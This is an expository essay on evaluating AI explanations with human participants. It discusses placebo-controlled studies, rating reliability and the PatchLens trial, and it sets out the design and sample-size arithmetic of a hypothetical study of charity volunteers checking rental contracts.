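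Whether a task is a proxy depends on who is doing it. A refused applicant who wants to know whether a second application will succeed needs to predict the bank's model, so a prediction test measures what that person needs. A doctor deciding whether to accept a diagnosis needs to know whether the model is right, which a prediction test does not measure.

### Placebo explanations

An explanation may improve people's performance simply because they work more carefully, or feel more confident, when some text accompanies the AI's advice, whatever information the text contains. Medical researchers handle a similar problem by giving one group of patients a pill with no active ingredient. Studies of explanations can do the same with a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the system's reasons.

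In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared useful explanations with placebos in an experiment with chess puzzles. Online workers practised two tactics: the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and the pin, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. When they chose a wrong move, an AI assistant recommended the right one. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw a placebo, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third saw a useful explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then solved up to five new puzzles without help.

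The researchers scored each puzzle by speed and accuracy together:

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

Someone who solves a puzzle in the minimum of two moves scores 0.129 if it takes 30 seconds and 0.102 if it takes 48. These were the average scores:

| Explanation | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

In the test, people who had seen useful explanations did significantly better than those who had seen placebos (*p* = 0.024), but not significantly better than those who had seen no explanation. During practice, when the AI was helping, the placebo group had the highest average and did significantly better than the group without explanations. A researcher who tested people only during practice might therefore have chosen the placebos over the useful explanations.

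Participants' ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups on satisfaction with the practice session (*p* = 0.50), satisfaction with the assistant (*p* = 0.85) or the perceived power of the explanations (*p* = 0.21). Shymanski and colleagues conclude that surveys alone are inadequate for judging explanations. They also cite a small 2019 study of a nutrition app in which placebos increased trust about as much as real explanations did.

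The chess study had about 30 people per group, so its survey could have missed a real difference in ratings. The researchers also left out 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished the puzzle, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. They kept 56 to 57 per cent of the attempts in every group, so useful explanations don't seem to have helped more people reach a solution within those limits, and their benefit appears only among the attempts that remained.

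The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves to teach chess tactics, not to describe how the AI chose its moves. The experiment shows that informative text can teach people more than empty text, but it doesn't test whether faithfulness matters.

### Who is giving the rating?

Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about the parts of a neural network, such as what a unit represents. Fifteen people rated its answers on seven qualities, including usefulness and trustworthiness. For one image model, beginners gave an average of 4.17 out of 5 and experts 3.76. For another, the averages were 4.40 and 3.75. A developer could raise the average just by recruiting more beginners.

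Two people rating the same answer gave the same score only about 32 per cent of the time. Chouman and colleagues attribute the low agreement mainly to experts' stricter standards and point out that 76 to 78 per cent of pairs of ratings were within one point of each other. But two people who each picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would agree exactly 33 per cent of the time and come within one point 78 per cent of the time. The ratings may still contain some information about the answers, but these agreement rates are not evidence that they do.

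Ratings can still tell a developer whether people would want to use an explanation. They are poor evidence that it helps people do anything.

### PatchLens: letting non-experts experiment on a model

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built and tested a website where people without a background in machine learning can investigate a language model themselves, rather than just read an explanation. It offers activation patching and the logit lens, which shows the words the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer.

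To try patching, a user enters two unfinished sentences, one about where the Eiffel Tower is and a matching one about the Colosseum. The model completes them with "Paris" and "Rome". The user then drags an activation from the first sentence to the matching layer of the second. If the model now completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris", the activation carried information that can change the answer.

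The project began with a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who ran code to use the logit lens. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of potentially interesting behaviour. One student gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to look for gender stereotypes. Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the last one predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". But the student did not know how to draw general conclusions about the model from this example. Other students complained that the logit lens only showed what was in the model. They wanted to change something and see what happened.

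The researchers then built PatchLens and tested a first version with ten other philosophy students. It scored 51.9 out of 100 for usability, well below the usual benchmark of 68. Participants couldn't navigate it without help, so the researchers added more guidance.

The main trial included 61 people, recruited online, who had no formal background in AI. Of these, 32 were randomly assigned to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of how a language model is built. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. One question asked what a chatbot's explanation of its own answer is. The correct choice was that it is newly generated text that sounds plausible, not a record of the model's internal steps.

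| Result | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who mentioned trouble operating the tool | 34% | 10% |
| People who mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge | 9% | 45% |

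PatchLens users answered 1.22 fewer questions correctly than Transformer Explainer users. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. This range includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that either tool was better. It doesn't show that they were equally good either, because an advantage of two or more questions for Transformer Explainer also fits the data. Any advantage for PatchLens on these questions was probably no more than about a third of a question.

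The trial was too small to settle the matter. Lincroft and colleagues calculate that it could reliably detect only a difference of at least 2.20 questions. Transformer Explainer came out ahead in every version of the analysis, but the size of the gap varied. One question used the term "weights", which only Transformer Explainer taught, and leaving out that question reduced the gap to 0.91. Adding back six people whom the researchers had excluded, mostly for changing their answers to qualify for the study, reduced it to 0.54.

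The scores don't show how much anyone learned from either tool, because nobody took the test beforehand and no group took it without using a tool. Most participants used generative AI several times a week and may have known some of the answers already. The test also included only questions that either tool could have prepared people for, so it didn't measure whether PatchLens users had learned what only PatchLens teaches, such as what a successful patch proves.

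The difference in prompts is the most striking result, but the tools' designs partly explain it. PatchLens shows nothing until someone enters a prompt, and its tutorial invites people to try their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already entered, and nine people never ran another. PatchLens users often adapted questions from the tutorial. After an example about a favourite colour, for instance, one person wrote "Earlier I told you my favorite kind of pet." This suggests that non-experts will experiment on a model if a tool teaches them how to ask a question, but not that they will interpret the answer correctly.

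The trial also didn't include a downstream task, such as noticing a chatbot's mistake. Knowing how language models work may not help with that. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, in which a short lesson on how a model works and where it fails did not stop people from following its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of its correct ones. But in a 2026 study by Clerc and colleagues, a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a model's responses.

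### Choosing the person, the task and the cases

A better test starts with a person who has a task to do. Suppose volunteers at a tenants' charity use an AI to check whether long rental contracts allow the landlord to raise the rent this year. The volunteers know about housing but have no training in machine learning. With each answer, the AI can show the clause it relied on. The charity wants to know whether seeing the clause helps volunteers catch wrong answers.

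The researchers take 20 old contracts, so that no tenant suffers from a mistake, and ask a housing lawyer for the right answers. The AI must get some of them wrong so that the researchers can test whether people notice errors. Suppose it gets 14 right and six wrong. In three of the six, it misreads the relevant clause, and in the other three, it misses an amendment on the last page that cancels the clause.

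These two kinds of error test different properties of the explanation. When the AI misreads a clause, a faithful explanation shows that clause, and a volunteer who reads it carefully can spot the mistake. When the AI overlooks an amendment, the explanation may show the clause the AI relied on, but the volunteer also needs the amendment to answer the question. A convincing clause might even stop them from reading to the last page. If volunteers catch 80 per cent of the misreadings and 20 per cent of the overlooked amendments, an average of 50 per cent would hide how often they miss the amendments.

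Before the study, the researchers have to check that the AI relied on the clauses it shows. They can delete or change a clause and see whether the answer changes. Without this check, the "real" explanations could be false.

### Four versions of the explanation

The researchers randomly assign each volunteer to one of four groups. All groups see the same contracts and the same answers from the AI. Only the explanations differ. Imagine a tenant who moved in last year, and a contract that allows rent increases only after two years. The AI has misread this and answers "Yes":

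| Group | What volunteers see |
|---|---|
| No explanation | "Yes." |
| Placebo | "Yes, according to the terms of this contract." |
| Real explanation | "Yes", with the clause the AI relied on: "After the first two years, the landlord may raise the rent once a year." |
| False explanation | "Yes", with a clause the AI did not rely on: "The landlord must give two months' notice of any rent increase." |

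The placebo shows whether any accompanying text has an effect. The false explanation is as specific as the real one and looks just as relevant, but doesn't show what the AI relied on. Comparing these two groups with the group that sees real explanations can separate several possible effects. The percentages below are shares of errors caught:

| None | Placebo | False | Real | Likely interpretation |
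|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% | Seeing the clause the AI relied on helped |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Any text made volunteers more careful |
| 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | Seeing part of the contract helped, whether or not the AI relied on it |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | Real explanations didn't help, and false ones did harm |

A study with only the "None" and "Real" groups would show the same 20-point improvement in the first three rows, although only the first row is evidence that faithfulness mattered. The last row gives the charity a reason not to use a method that sometimes shows the wrong clause, but in the two-group study it would look like a harmless failure. Because some volunteers see misleading text, the researchers should tell everyone beforehand that explanations may be wrong, and tell them afterwards which ones were.

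### What to measure

The researchers can measure five outcomes:

| Outcome | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Errors caught | Share of the AI's wrong answers that volunteers reject, reported beside the share of right answers they reject |
| Predictions on new cases | Whether volunteers can say how the AI will answer a contract they haven't seen before |
| Time | Minutes per contract |
| Confidence against accuracy | How sure volunteers say they are, compared with how often they are right |
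| Transfer | Errors caught a week later in new contracts, without explanations |

For this charity, catching errors is the real task. Predictions show whether volunteers have learned how the AI behaves, for example that it overlooks amendments. Confidence matters because volunteers who are unsure can ask a lawyer. If they are 85 per cent sure on average but right only 65 per cent of the time, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points and will ask too rarely. Reporting time separately is better than combining it with accuracy, as the chess score did, because a fast wrong answer and a slow right one have very different consequences for a tenant.

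The study contains far more errors than volunteers would normally see. Volunteers may do better than an AI that is wrong on 30 per cent of contracts but worse than one that is rarely wrong, because they also reject some of its right answers. They might also become less watchful when errors are rare. The charity therefore needs to know how often volunteers accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones, not just their overall accuracy.

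The researchers should choose the main outcome and the main comparison before they see any data. Here the outcome could be the number of errors people catch, and the comparison could be between real explanations and placebos. If they tested five independent outcomes at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. They should also decide in advance whom to exclude, and analyse everyone else in the group they were assigned to, including people who gave up.

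### How many people are enough?

The number of participants depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose volunteers catch 60 per cent of errors with a placebo, and the charity would adopt the real explanations if they raised this to 70 per cent. A common formula for the number of people in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.6 and *p*₂ is 0.7. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent threshold for significance. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80 per cent, which means that the study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real:

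*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353

By the same formula, with 30 people in each group, the study could reliably detect a rise from 60 per cent only if it reached about 90 per cent. Few explanations are likely to help that much. Many experiments with explanations have had groups of this size or smaller, so when they find no benefit, that is often weak evidence that there is none. Small studies that do find a statistically significant benefit also tend to exaggerate it, because only a large measured difference can reach significance.

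The figure of 353 assumes that each person judges one wrong answer. In this study, each volunteer judges six, which reduces the number of people needed, but not to a sixth. Careful volunteers tend to catch many errors and careless ones few, so a person's second answer provides less new information than an answer from someone else. If *m* is the number of errors each person judges and *r* is the correlation between one person's answers, the number becomes:

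*n* × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) / *m*

With a correlation of 0.2, the study would need 353 × 2 / 6, or about 118 people per group and 472 in total. Each additional contract per volunteer reduces that number by less than the one before. Even with unlimited contracts per volunteer, the study would need about 71 people per group.

Six errors are also too few to represent every mistake the AI could make. The researchers could collect 60 and give each volunteer a random six, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusually easy contracts.

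A small charity can't recruit 472 volunteers, but it could test fewer versions, or show each volunteer some contracts with real explanations and others with placebos. The second design usually needs fewer people, but volunteers may apply what they learned from one version to the next. The charity could also recruit members of the public online and then check the result with its own volunteers. Much smaller studies can find obvious problems. A study of ten students showed that people got lost in the first version of PatchLens, but it was too small to show whether the tool taught them anything.

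### Can language models stand in for participants?

Using a language model in place of the volunteers would be much cheaper. The available evidence is about models rating explanations, which is a simpler task than using them. Chouman and colleagues had people and two language models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.1, rate answers about the same image model. The average rating out of 5 was 4.01 from people, 4.25 from GPT-5.1 and 4.60 from Claude.

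Subtracting a fixed amount from the models' ratings would not correct them, because GPT-5.1 rated the answers as much easier to understand than people did (4.77 against 4.01) but as slightly less correct (3.86 against 4.05). A study of non-experts especially needs accurate ratings of comprehensibility, and a language model trained on vast amounts of technical text is poorly suited to provide them.

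Replacing human participants with a language model raises further problems when a study tests how people use explanations, because many of the effects that matter most come from people's limited time, attention and knowledge. People skip explanations, stop reading a long contract or trust a confident sentence because checking it is tiresome. A language model can process a 15-page contract in seconds. Researchers can instruct it to act like a busy volunteer, but the result would be a prediction of the behavior the study was supposed to measure.

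If researchers use one model to simulate 10,000 participants, they get a very precise estimate of what that model does, but the estimate can still be far from what people do. The narrow confidence interval would then make the result look more certain than it is.

Language models are more useful for preparing a study. Researchers can use one to look for ambiguous wording and to check the placebo texts. If the model predicts the AI's answers to new contracts better after reading those texts, they probably contain information after all. Researchers can also use a strong model to test whether the real explanation contains enough information for the task. If the model can't find the AI's error when given the explanation and the contract, volunteers may struggle too. If it does find the error, the information is there, but a person might still miss it.

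Researchers could eventually justify giving simulated volunteers a larger role by testing them as Moshkovitz and colleagues propose testing other automatic measures. They would give the model the same contracts and explanations as real volunteers, then compare how much real explanations improve on placebos for the model and for people. If real explanations helped the model catch 25 per cent more errors than placebos did, but helped people catch only 8 per cent more, the model would be a poor guide to the size of the benefit. It might still rank explanations in the right order, which researchers could check by testing several versions on people. They would have to repeat the comparison for patients reading about a diagnosis, because a model that imitates housing volunteers well may not imitate patients well.
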